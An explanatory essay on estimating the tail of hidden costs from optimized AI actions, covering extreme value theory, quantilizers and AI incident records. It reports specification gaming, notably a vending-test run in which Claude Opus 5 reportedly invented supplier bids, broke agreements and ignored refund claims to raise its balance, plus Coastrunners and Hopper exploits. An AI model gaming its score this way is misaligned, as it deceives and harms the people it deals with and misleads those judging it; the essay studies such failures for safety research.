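# Estimating the Tail of Hidden Costs from Strongly Optimized AI Actions

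## Hidden costs and the shape of their tail

The hidden cost of an action is the harm it does that its goal leaves out. AI systems usually work toward something measurable, such as a price, a game score or a bank balance, but the people who set the goal care about more than the measure. The omitted harm is usually small. The tail of its distribution describes how often it is very large, and an average over everyday cases reveals little about that. How slowly the tail falls affects whether an AI system should push its measure as high as it can, copy what people ordinarily do, or do something in between. Most of the tools for studying the tail come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events such as floods and insurance catastrophes.

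### The score and what it leaves out

Suppose a company has an AI agent buy spare parts for its delivery vans and tells the agent to pay as little as possible. Shopping with AI is already ordinary: NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure of 59% for the share of US shoppers who planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. The price, counted so that a lower price scores higher, is the agent's proxy score, U: the measurable quantity that the company tells the system to increase. The hidden cost, C, is the harm from a purchase that the price does not register. A part may wear out early. The seller may leak the company's card details, or the brake pads may be counterfeit and fail on the road. If U* stands for how good the purchase really is for the company, with everything in the same unit, then

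U* = U − C.

A cost is hidden if the agent's score doesn't include it. Counterfeit brake pads are a hidden cost as long as buying them doesn't lower the score, even if the company knows that counterfeits exist. A purchase can also do good that the score doesn't include, such as keeping a reliable local supplier in business. This is a hidden benefit, and it makes C negative.

Other papers use different notation for the same split. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides performance into an explicit reward U and an implicit reward I, with U* = U + I, so C = −I. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the training of language models on human feedback and write the proxy as true value plus error, U = V + X. This gives V = U − X, so the error X is the hidden cost.

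Carey's examples of the gap come mostly from games and simulations. An AI system playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners learned to raise its score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race. In a test closer to the purchasing agent, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, haggling with suppliers and handling refund demands. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the headline score as the account balance at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a competitive run by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. During the run, the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The balance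 doesn't record any of this conduct, and unpaid refunds increase it.

### From imitation to optimization

The hidden cost an agent causes depends on how it picks its actions. The reference point is the base distribution, D, which describes the actions that people, or a model imitating them, would ordinarily take. For the van parts, the last 1,000 orders by the company's buyers can serve as a sample from D. A kind of order that buyers place every week has more weight in D than one they place once a decade.

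An imitating agent draws an action at random from D, so on average it pays as much as the buyers do and causes as much unscored harm. An optimizing agent chooses the action with the highest proxy score, which here is the cheapest offer it can find. That offer need not resemble any of the company's past orders. It may come from a seller with no history, at a price that any human buyer would distrust.

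The quantilizer lies between the two. It draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, calls it a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With q = 0.1, the purchasing agent sorts the 1,000 orders by price and picks one of the 100 cheapest at random. Each of those 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, up from 1 in 1,000 under imitation. In general, no order becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which here means ten times. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches always picking the best-scoring action, but, as Carey defines it, only among actions that D contains, whereas an unrestricted optimizer may choose actions outside D. The best value of q depends on what form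 the hidden cost can take.

### Tails, and a number to describe them

Write P(C > x) for the probability that the hidden cost exceeds x. The tail is the behaviour of this probability as x grows. A bounded tail reaches zero at some finite cost and stays there. Among tails that never reach zero, the exponential distribution marks the dividing line. Under an exponential, every further unit of cost shrinks the probability by the same factor; if the mean is 1, each extra unit divides it by about 2.7. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. (By this rule a bounded tail is an extreme case of a light one.)

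The best-known heavy tail is the power law, of which the Pareto distribution is the standard example. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding a given cost shrinks by a fixed factor each time the cost doubles, whereas under an exponential distribution it shrinks by a fixed factor each time the cost rises by a fixed amount. Incomes roughly follow a power law and heights do not, so, as Nair and colleagues point out, one is much more likely to meet someone with ten times the average income than someone ten times the average height. They also warn that the terminology varies between fields. Some people reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws and others for distributions with infinite variance, so the term means little without a definition.

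A single number, the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi), captures most of these differences. It comes from a theorem about excesses. Keep only the costs above some high threshold and record by how much each one exceeds it. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the excess, if it settles into any definite form at all, settles into a generalized Pareto distribution. In the notation of Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, this amounts to

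P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

with e^(−x/β) on the right-hand side when ξ = 0. The parameter β only stretches or shrinks the scale. When ξ is negative, the expression hits zero at x = −β/ξ, and the tail is bounded; ξ = −1 gives a straight line down to zero, which is the uniform distribution. When ξ is zero the tail falls roughly exponentially. A positive ξ gives a power law, and the larger ξ is, the more slowly the tail falls. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) puts both the exponential and the normal distribution, or bell curve, at zero. Among everyday quantities, temperatures usually have a negative ξ and rainfall and financial data a positive one, according to Mhalla (2025), in *Week 9*, a set of lecture slides on extreme values.

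Some papers instead report the tail index α = 1/ξ, for which smaller values mean heavier tails. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), for example, gives its thresholds in α and writes γ for the shape parameter. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a value of 0.7 implies an infinite mean if it is α but a finite mean if it is ξ.

The mean becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1. The St. Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle that Chen and Wang retell, shows how this can happen even though every outcome is finite. The lottery pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payoff adds one dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them. If the payoffs are losses instead, the average of a growing sample never settles, because occasionally a new loss is comparable to all the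 earlier ones combined. Chen and Wang collect estimates from several fields that imply an infinite mean: an α of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents (a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7), around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms. The harms of AI agents need not follow the same pattern as these losses from human affairs and natural hazards, but the estimates make it hard to dismiss an infinite mean as a mathematical curiosity.

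Mhalla's shorthand of labelling ξ = 0 "light-tailed" fails for the lognormal, a common distribution whose tail is heavy even though its ξ is exactly zero. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the bell curve, and it tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. Its tail is heavy because it falls more slowly than any exponential. Its ξ is zero because, as *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains, a lognormal resembles a Pareto whose exponent α rises slowly as the values grow. Over a limited range it can pass for a power law, but far enough out it falls faster than every power law. Data can therefore also make ξ look too large. In the simulations of *Detecting tail behavior* (2015), two standard estimators applied to lognormal data both put ξ well above zero.

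### Three costs with the same average

Suppose the hidden cost of an ordinary order averages 1, in whatever unit the company uses. Three distributions with that average give very different chances of a large loss.

| Hidden cost | ξ | Above 2 | Above 5 | Above 20 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 14% | 0.7% | 2 in a billion | 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
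| Pareto, minimum 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 1% | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The probability of a cost above 20 is e^(−20) under the exponential distribution and (0.5/20)² = 0.000625 under the Pareto distribution with α = 2. The Pareto probability is about 300,000 times the exponential one.

The exponential and the Pareto would be hard to tell apart from typical orders. The median cost is 0.69 under the exponential and 0.71 under the Pareto, and the exponential gives the higher probability of exceeding any threshold between about 0.7 and 4.3. The two differ clearly only at high costs, where observations are scarce. A million orders would bring some 625 costs above 20 under the Pareto and almost certainly none under the exponential, but 1,000 orders drawn from the Pareto would include no such cost a little more than half the time. This Pareto also has infinite variance, as does every power law with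 α of 2 or less, so the usual margin of error for an average does not apply to it.

The mean and ξ don't determine the probability of a large loss either. The Pareto in the table starts at 0.5. A generalized Pareto that starts at zero, with the same mean of 1 and the same ξ of 0.5, exceeds 20 about 23 times in 10,000, nearly four times as often. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail falls, but not how much probability is in it. A lognormal with a mean of 1, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, has the same ξ as the exponential, but its chance of exceeding 20 is about 2.4 in 10,000, which is far closer to the Pareto's. The lognormal falls well below the Pareto only further out, and it is about 150 times less likely to exceed 100.

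### Large harms, small benefits

C can be negative, so it has a right tail of harms and a left tail of benefits, and the two can have different shapes. Nair and colleagues define heavy tails only for the right side, but their definition also works for benefits when applied to −C.

The hidden harms of van parts can be much larger than the hidden benefits. A bad brake pad can kill someone, while a part that is better than its price suggests saves a repair or two. But when an agent chooses which chemical compounds a laboratory should test, an unscored by-product of one experiment might be worth more than the whole project, and an unscored accident might do damage on the same scale.

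Carey built test tasks of both kinds. In a pinball game, the score was the ordinary in-game score, and the hidden cost was a fixed penalty for every moment the player kept the ball trapped between two bumpers, a trick the designer did not want. The hidden cost could never fall below zero, so hidden benefits were impossible. In a second task, an agent drove a car between two hills and was rewarded for moving right, although the designer wanted it to finish quickly. Carey treats the difference between reward and performance in this task as unbounded in both directions.

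An average over both tails can hide either one. If 999 orders each bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the thousandth does harm of 900, the average is still a small net benefit per order. The left tail, which contains the hidden benefits, also determines how much is lost through caution. MIRI notes that agents which avoid extraordinary strategies reduce the benefits of powerful AI along with the risks. That loss is small if large hidden benefits are impossible, but it may not be small if they are as large as the harms. The strategy with the best guarantee therefore depends on how large the hidden benefits can be.

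### What could happen and what usually does

Discussions of AI risk often conflate the largest hidden cost that any available action could cause with the distribution of hidden costs under ordinary behaviour. Carey distinguishes them, using k for an upper bound on the average hidden cost under D and c for an upper bound on the hidden cost of any single action, if one exists. For the van parts, k might be a few dollars an order, while c would have to be at least the cost of a fatal crash.

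A history of small hidden costs is much stronger evidence about k than about c. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Traders' ordinary orders do not crash markets, so a history of millions of trades could show only a small hidden cost. The system might still find a sequence of orders that no trader has ever placed. Fitting the tail more carefully would not reveal the cost of that sequence, because the history contains nothing like it.

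The opposite mistake is to conclude that the tail is harmless because losses have a ceiling. The world contains a finite amount of money, so no financial loss is unlimited. Chen and Wang address this objection to infinite-mean models, replying that such models often fit the data better and that cutting off the tail may give misleading results. For example, suppose the hidden cost follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and ξ = 2, so that half of all costs are below 4. If any cost above a ceiling is counted as the ceiling itself, the average cost is 1,999 with a ceiling of one million and 19,999 with a ceiling of 100 million. Both averages are finite, but they depend almost wholly on the ceiling. The two cases differ only in costs above a million, which occur once in 1,000 orders.

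Kwa and colleagues face the same difficulty with language models. A model that reads a limited length of text has finitely many possible inputs, so the errors in its reward are technically bounded. They call such a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A ceiling is therefore useful only when it is low compared with the losses that matter. Limiting the purchasing agent to 500 dollars an order caps the price of the brake pads but not the damage they can do.

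## Which strategy each kind of hidden cost favours

An estimate of the tail is useful for choosing between imitation, quantilization and optimization. Carey compared the guarantees of the three strategies under different limits on hidden harm and hidden benefit, and no strategy had the best guarantee in every case.

### The decision problem

Carey calls the set-up a robust reward problem. The agent knows the available actions, the proxy score U of each one, and the base distribution D. It does not know the hidden cost C of any particular action, only that C averages at most k under D, and perhaps that C cannot go above or below certain values.

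A strategy S assigns a probability to each action, and E_S[C] stands for the average hidden cost when the agent draws its actions from S. The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed value, which means the highest average of U − C under the least favourable hidden cost that fits what the agent knows:

max over S of [ min over C of E_S[U − C] ], where E_D[C] ≤ k.

The condition on k amounts to trusting what people ordinarily do. The company's buyers may forget to warn the agent about counterfeit brake pads, but if they seldom buy counterfeits themselves, their orders do little hidden harm on average. Without such a condition, any action might be ruinous, and no strategy would have a guarantee. The condition also assumes that the average is finite. If harm under D follows a power law with ξ of 1 or more and has no upper limit, while hidden benefits are limited, no finite k is large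 enough and even imitation has no guarantee.

This standard is pessimistic. A strategy with a poor guarantee may still do well on most real tasks, because hidden costs rarely fall in the least favourable place.

### Unlimited harm, limited benefits

Suppose that an action can do any amount of hidden harm but no hidden good, so that C is never negative. Taylor's original result covers this case. A quantilizer Q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, so

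E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = E_D[C]/q ≤ k/q.

The average hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times k for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of actions, and at most 100 times k for one that draws from the top 1%.

In an example with 10,000 equally likely actions, 10 exploit an error in the score. Those 10 score highest and have a hidden cost of 100 each, and the rest have none. Imitation picks an exploit once in 1,000 draws on average, so its average hidden cost is 0.1. A 1% quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions, so one draw in ten is an exploit and the average hidden cost is 10, which is exactly k/q. The optimizer always picks an exploit, so its hidden cost is 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the intuition with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so a random pick is very likely safe. Ranking by score makes a random pick less safe to some extent,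 because it can put all the rotten apples in the part from which the agent draws.

No strategy scores higher than a quantilizer with the same guaranteed limit on average hidden cost. Any strategy S has an action whose probability it raises most relative to D, by a factor of r. The whole hidden cost could fall on that action, in which case its average would be k under D but rk under S. A quantilizer with q = 1/r also has an average hidden cost of at most rk, and it scores at least as well as S because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the factor r allows.

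The same argument counts against any method that settles on a single action. With 10,000 equally likely actions, always choosing one of them means r = 10,000, and in the example above, knowing that k = 0.1 would still allow a hidden cost of 1,000. Carey points out that this applies to agents that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour, if they choose only one action. An agent that gives any probability to an action outside D has no guarantee, because k doesn't limit the hidden cost of such actions.

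The best q depends on how fast the score improves. Suppose k is $3 an order and the buyers pay $200 on average. The cheapest half of their orders average $175, the cheapest tenth $140 and the cheapest hundredth $120. The table shows the average price plus the largest possible average hidden cost, first with no hidden benefits and then with hidden benefits of up to $10 an order.

| Strategy | Average price | Hidden cost, no benefits | Total | Hidden cost, benefits up to $10 | Total |
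|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $200 | $3 | $203 | $3 | $203 |
| q = 0.5 | $175 | $6 | $181 | $16 | $191 |
| q = 0.1 | $140 | $30 | $170 | $120 | $260 |
| q = 0.01 | $120 | $300 | $420 | $1,290 | $1,410 |

If there are no hidden benefits, q = 0.1 has the best guarantee of the four. Halving q adds k/q to the possible hidden cost, so each further halving has to save more than the one before to improve the guarantee.

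Even small hidden benefits change the answer a good deal. If an order can bring a benefit of at most b, then C + b is never negative, and the same proof applied to C + b gives

E_Q[C] ≤ (k + b)/q − b.

With b = $10, the bound for q = 0.1 rises from $30 to $120, and the milder quantilizer with q = 0.5 becomes the best choice. This is because an average harm of $3 is now compatible with much larger harms on some orders. If nine orders in ten each bring a benefit of $10 and the cheapest tenth each do $120 of harm, the average harm is still $3.

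### Limited harm, unlimited benefits

Now suppose that no action can do more than c of hidden harm, but that hidden benefits have no limit. Let m be the smallest ratio of S's probabilities to D's, taken over the actions in D. It is 1 for imitation and 0 for any strategy that never takes some action that people take. Any S is then a mixture: with probability m the agent imitates D, and otherwise it draws from some other distribution that never includes the action where the ratio is smallest. The imitating part has an average hidden cost of at most k and the other part at most c, so

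E_S[C] ≤ mk + (1 − m)c.

The worst-case hidden reward is −c + m(c − k). It can occur when every action costs c except the one whose probability under S is lowest relative to its probability under D, and that action has a hidden benefit large enough to bring the average cost under D down to k.

A quantilizer with q below 1 drops the worst-scoring actions, so its m is 0. Its worst case is therefore c, the same as the optimizer's, but its score is lower. Mixing imitation with optimization doesn't help either. The mixture's guarantee is a weighted average of the two pure guarantees, E_D[U] − k for imitation and max U − c for optimization, so it can't exceed the larger one. (Carey's theorem, as printed, puts every strategy's guarantee below both values, but the proof supports only the claim about the larger one.) The company should optimize if the best score exceeds the average score by more than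 c − k, and imitate otherwise.

In the van example, suppose the cheapest offer is $110. If a hidden cost can never exceed $50, the optimizer's guaranteed total is $160, compared with $203 for imitation and $190 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If the limit is $500, the optimizer's total rises to $610 and imitation has the lowest total, so the quantilizer is not the best choice under either limit.

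The optimizer does better when harm and benefit are both limited. If hidden benefits are impossible and harm cannot exceed c, the quantilizer's hidden cost is at most the smaller of k/q and c. With a limit of $500, q = 0.1 still guarantees a total cost of at most $170, far better than the optimizer's $610. With a limit of $50, the optimizer's $160 is slightly better. A limit on harm is therefore a reason to optimize only if the limit is low compared with the savings.

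### No limit on either side

If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, imitating D is the only strategy with a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than D does and some other action less often. If the first action has a hidden cost and the second has a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel on average under D, the other strategy has an average loss. Scaling up both makes that loss arbitrarily large, while the average under D stays at zero.

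Even a very mild quantilizer can fail this way. If it drops only the most expensive 1% of orders, it might lose the ones from the careful supplier whose parts prevent accidents, and the benefit from those orders might have been offsetting serious harm elsewhere. According to MIRI, Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in D tend to have very high or very low expected value.

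This result assumes the company knows only the net average. If the company records harms separately from benefits, Taylor's proof applies to the harms, because they are never negative, and the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the average harm under D. For example, if the recorded harms average $4 an order under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most $40 of harm an order on average, however large the benefits are. The agent may still lose benefits that the buyers used to obtain, and this bound does not count those losses.

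Knowing the variance of the hidden cost also restores a guarantee. If C has a standard deviation of σ under D, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

E_Q[C] ≤ k + σ√((1 − q)/q),

which is k + 3σ for q = 0.1 and about k + 10σ for q = 0.01. The variance is infinite if either tail is a power law with ξ of 0.5 or more, so this bound is available only for lighter tails.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use related assumptions for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the true reward has a fixed variance and a known correlation r with the proxy under a reference policy, which serves as D. They then train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with those assumptions. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, with a heavier penalty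 when r is small. In tests on five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalized departures from the reference policy. Their guarantee is also limited to D, because the true reward can be arbitrarily bad where the reference policy never goes.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the strategies in 2019 on three small tasks: the hill-climbing car, the pinball game and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper was meant to stay upright and move forward, but its proxy score was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for pinball. The imitators were neural networks that learned to copy all the demonstrations, while the quantilizers copied only those with the best proxy scores. The optimizers learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score.

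In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high proxy score and a low true score. The Hopper optimizer, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers got a better true score than the optimizers in every task, although this did not follow from the theory in any of them.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory might suggest, because pinball is the only one of the three tasks where hidden benefits are impossible, and so the only one where Taylor's bound applies.

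The mismatch is consistent with the theorems, because they concern the worst case over all possible hidden costs and each experiment has one particular hidden cost. Hopper went well because people's runs with more forward lean also tended to have better true scores, so selecting for lean selected better runs. Carey also names two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The agents have only a sample from D, and a trained network only approximates the intended quantilizer. Small samples may have mattered a lot in pinball. The methods and results sections give different ranges of q, but if the pinball quantilizers went down to q = 0.01, as the results indicate, the strictest one had about four games to copy.

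### How quantilizers fail

Quantilizers suit tasks where most actions score modestly and do little harm, a smaller group scores well and still does little harm, and a very small group scores highest by doing a lot of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect this pattern: finding a way to cheat the score should take more optimization than finding the behaviour the designers want. The paper lists quantilizers among designs that limit how strongly an AI system optimizes.

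Even then, q has to be in the right range. In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose the 490 ranked just below the exploits are good and harmless, and the rest are mediocre. With q = 0.05, the agent draws from the top 500, nearly all of them good, and the average hidden cost is 2. With q = 0.5, it mostly picks mediocre actions. With q = 0.001, it picks only exploits and does as much harm as the optimizer.

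In other tasks no value of q works. If every seller who charges less than $150 deals in counterfeits, the agent can save much money only by doing harm. The score itself is then wrong, and a milder quantilizer only optimizes it less strongly. Taylor's bound still holds in all of these situations, but it only limits how bad the result can be, and the company cannot use it to work out which pattern it faces.

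One alternative design picks at random among actions that score within, say, 5% of the best. It avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to pick an exploit, because few harmless actions may score that high. It works better when the designers cap the score and ensure that a safe action nearly reaches the cap. For example, if the goal is to make a single paperclip and the wire and tools are at hand, many harmless plans score about as well as any other. The designers must still be right that a safe plan exists.

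Discarding the very highest-scoring actions helps only if there is evidence that the harm is concentrated among them. In the example, an agent that drew from ranks 11 to 110 would avoid every exploit. But each of those 100 actions would still be 100 times as likely as under D, so the guarantee on hidden cost would be no better, and the score would be lower.

Repeated choices cause a different problem, and MIRI reports that Taylor's paper acknowledges it. Suppose the agent places 20 orders and applies q = 0.1 to each separately. If the harms add up, the bound on the total is ten times what it is under imitation. But some harms depend on the combination of orders, as when a faulty batch of brake pads that would be a nuisance in one van is fitted to the whole fleet and causes a disaster. A sequence of 20 orders can become 10²⁰ times as likely as it was among the buyers, so k provides almost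 no bound on such harms.

Applying q = 0.1 to the whole plan of 20 orders restores the tenfold bound but gives up most of the savings. If prices are independent and normally distributed, the average saving per order falls by more than three quarters.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. That is fewer than seven bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q = 0.000001.

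Suppose we draw a long list of actions at random from D. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top fraction q, so the first such action probably appears early in the list, and stating its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer that can output only a few bits more than this could therefore name that action or a better one. Conversely, if a strategy takes n bits to specify, at least about one in 2ⁿ random bit strings will produce it, so a quantilizer over random strings, with q somewhat below one in 2ⁿ, will do at least as well. If the two designs are equivalent, quantilization offers nothing beyond the older idea of restricting an AI system's output, which had already disappointed many people who hoped to control AI that way.

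The second half of the argument works only if D consists of random strings, and a sensible D does not. Almost all random motor commands would just make a coffee-making robot twitch, so q would have to be tiny for the robot to do anything useful. With a sensible D, most of the quantilizer's competence and safety come from D. For example, if D comes from people who steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 adds only two bits of selection and can still make coffee reliably.

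Taylor's bound also means that each extra bit of selection can at most double the hidden cost. The objection is right that quantilizing cannot make an agent much more capable than its base distribution while keeping it nearly as safe.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q answers from a model trained on human text and keep the best one. This takes 1/q times as much computation as a single draw and gains only log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, so the money may be better spent on a larger model. Rarer answers are also less trustworthy, because a model that imitates a good biologist on most draws may imitate a deceptive AI posing as one on a rare draw.

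One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people, in cases where the human data are safe and light selection is enough. This commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about the selection itself. Taylor's bound requires an upper limit on the average hidden cost under D and a lower limit on C, which caps hidden benefits. It does not require an upper limit on the hidden cost of a single action, although another commenter argued that the guarantee disappears without one, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

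There is still little practical experience with quantilizers. In a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter, a writer who has proposed making AI systems risk-averse calls training quantilizers an open problem.

### Which case is realistic

For an agent with a broad, open-ended task, the case with no limit on either side fits best. Ordinary actions can have large, remote consequences, both good and bad, and these may roughly cancel out across the actions people take but not across those a quantilizer takes. Imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee, but the resulting agent may work faster than people but not much better.

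Taylor's case is more plausible for narrow tasks that meet four conditions. A modest improvement on human performance must be enough, because a large one would need a very small q. The designers must have put everything important into the score or the demonstrations. The agent must not reduce the frequency of rare, large benefits that nobody has noticed. Finally, the score must rise steeply enough among ordinary actions to justify the added risk. Buying van parts might meet these conditions. Choosing compounds for a laboratory to test probably would not, because the hidden benefits can be too large.

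Carey concludes that quantilization has useful guarantees only when hidden benefits have a limit, but that it may help much more widely in practice, for instance where the proxy score is already close to the true score. A company that relied on the two scores being close would need some evidence of how close they are.

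## Defining the cost and finding loss records

The company needs records of hidden costs to find out how close its proxy score is to the true score. Before it can keep these records, it has to define a cost by deciding whose harm counts, what scale to use, how much activity each entry covers and what baseline to compare the harm with. All four choices can change the shape parameter ξ, so estimates of ξ are comparable only if they use similar definitions.

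### Whose harm, and on what scale

Suppose counterfeit brake pads cause a crash that injures another driver. If the company counts only its own losses, the crash costs it the van, a higher insurance premium and any damages it pays. Those losses cannot exceed the value of the company. Cirillo and Taleb (2016) make the same point about banks in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, where a loss of $15 billion has the same effect on a bank worth $10 billion as a loss of $10 billion. They leave out losses that spread from the bank to others. If the company counts everyone's harm, its own value no longer limits the total, so the tail can be bounded under the first definition and follow a power law under the second.

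Loss databases mostly use the narrower definition. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) uses three databases that cover losses to firms, public bodies and non-profits, but not to individuals. Harm to a customer enters the financial figures only if the firm pays compensation or a fine. Insurance claims are narrower still. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies how insurers might cover AI agents, and counts only the loss above a deductible and up to a limit. With a deductible of $1,000 and a limit of $100,000, a harm of $900 counts as zero and a harm of $5 million counts as $100,000. The limit bounds the tail of the claims even if the tail of the harm is unbounded.

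Differences and ratios must be meaningful on the cost scale, because ξ describes how far losses exceed a threshold. Dollars, hours of outage and numbers of people affected qualify, but labels such as "minor" and "severe" do not. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, likewise allows averages of measured severities but not of labels turned into numbers. For labels, it uses the probability that the harm reaches a stated level.

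Comparing the harm with the proxy score eventually requires a common unit. Converting at a fixed price leaves ξ unchanged because it only rescales the losses, but other conversions can change ξ a lot. If the dollar cost of a data breach grows with the square root of the number of records exposed, a ξ of 1.4 for records becomes 0.7 for dollars, so the mean is infinite in records but finite in dollars. It is safer to record each harm in its natural unit and convert it later by a stated rule.

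### Over what unit, and compared with what

In a worked example by Xu and colleagues, an AI agent repairs a piece of date-handling code and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read files or run checks, and one makes a small edit. The remaining action overwrites the live records without a trial run and accounts for nearly all the risk. The average risk per action would therefore be a poor measure of the job's danger. Xu and colleagues instead use the episode as the unit, which consists of one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did. The same command can be harmless in a test environment and cause large losses in a financial system, so the record should include the customer as well as the command. The unit should also match what a quantilizer ranks, so one that ranks whole plans needs records of harm per plan.

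Under the Pareto distribution in the first section's table, one order in 40,000 costs more than 100, so a company that places 1,000 independent orders a year has about a 2.5% chance of at least one such order. The total of a fixed number of independent losses from the same power law has the same ξ as a single loss but is more likely to be large. This calculation fails if the losses share a cause. One faulty software update could make the agent order bad parts for hundreds of customers on the same day, and a log of separate orders would then contain hundreds of small losses instead of one large one. Each entry should therefore identify any cause it shares with others. Multiple entries for the same incident also distort the data. Advisen, one of the cyber databases, lists the direct damage and the legal costs of an incident separately, and Eling and colleagues had to merge more than 150,000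 entries into 111,253 incidents.

The company's buyers would also have bought some bad parts. Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the AI system minus the loss under a stated baseline. If the agent's orders cause $5 of harm on average and the buyers' orders cause $3, the average incremental loss is $2. Nobody can observe what a buyer would have ordered in a case the agent handled, so the comparison needs a suitable study design, such as randomly assigning orders to the agent or a buyer.

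The choice of baseline affects the tails as well as the average. Suppose the company pairs each of the agent's orders with an independent order by a buyer and records the difference in harm. The agent's disasters then produce the largest positive differences, while the buyers' disasters produce the largest negative ones, which look like hidden benefits of using the agent. If the buyers' harms follow a power law, these apparent benefits have no upper limit, and Taylor's bound for quantilizers no longer applies. The company can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount from every order instead, such as the buyers' average harm of $3. This leaves the comparison between strategies unchanged, and if harm is never negative, no benefit can exceed $3.

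### What AI incident records contain

Even a well-defined loss may have too few records to support a tail estimate. Srivastava therefore separates three kinds of figure. Expected loss is an average. Stressed loss is the loss under a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, and it doesn't require a probability. Srivastava permits a tail figure, such as the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases), only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Where none exists, the evaluator reports stress scenarios and bounds. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, but its restriction on tail figures guards against an error, since any fitted curve will yield a tail figure whether or not the data support the curve's shape.

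Public records of AI incidents do not yet support such a distribution. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker is one of the most detailed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a version with 1,498 incidents. Each has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5.

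These ratings rank harms but do not give the distance between levels, and ξ depends on that distance. Suppose each rating is a tenth as common as the one below it. If each step up stands for a loss ten times larger, the ratings fit a power law with ξ = 1, and if the loss is a hundred times larger, ξ = 2. If each step adds a fixed $10,000, the tail falls exponentially and ξ = 0. Rating more incidents could not show which of these is right. Every loss beyond a certain size also gets the same rating of 5, so the ratings do not distinguish between losses in the part of the tail that matters most.

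Giudici and colleagues work within this limit by using the number of incidents at each level. Their concentration indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. The indices are highest for environmental and infrastructure harms, but that does not make those harms the most severe, since their direct ratings are mostly at the low end.

Self-driving cars have a longer record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. Of these, 33 were rated "negligible" and 39 "minor", together 96% of the total. Three were rated "substantial" and none "severe".

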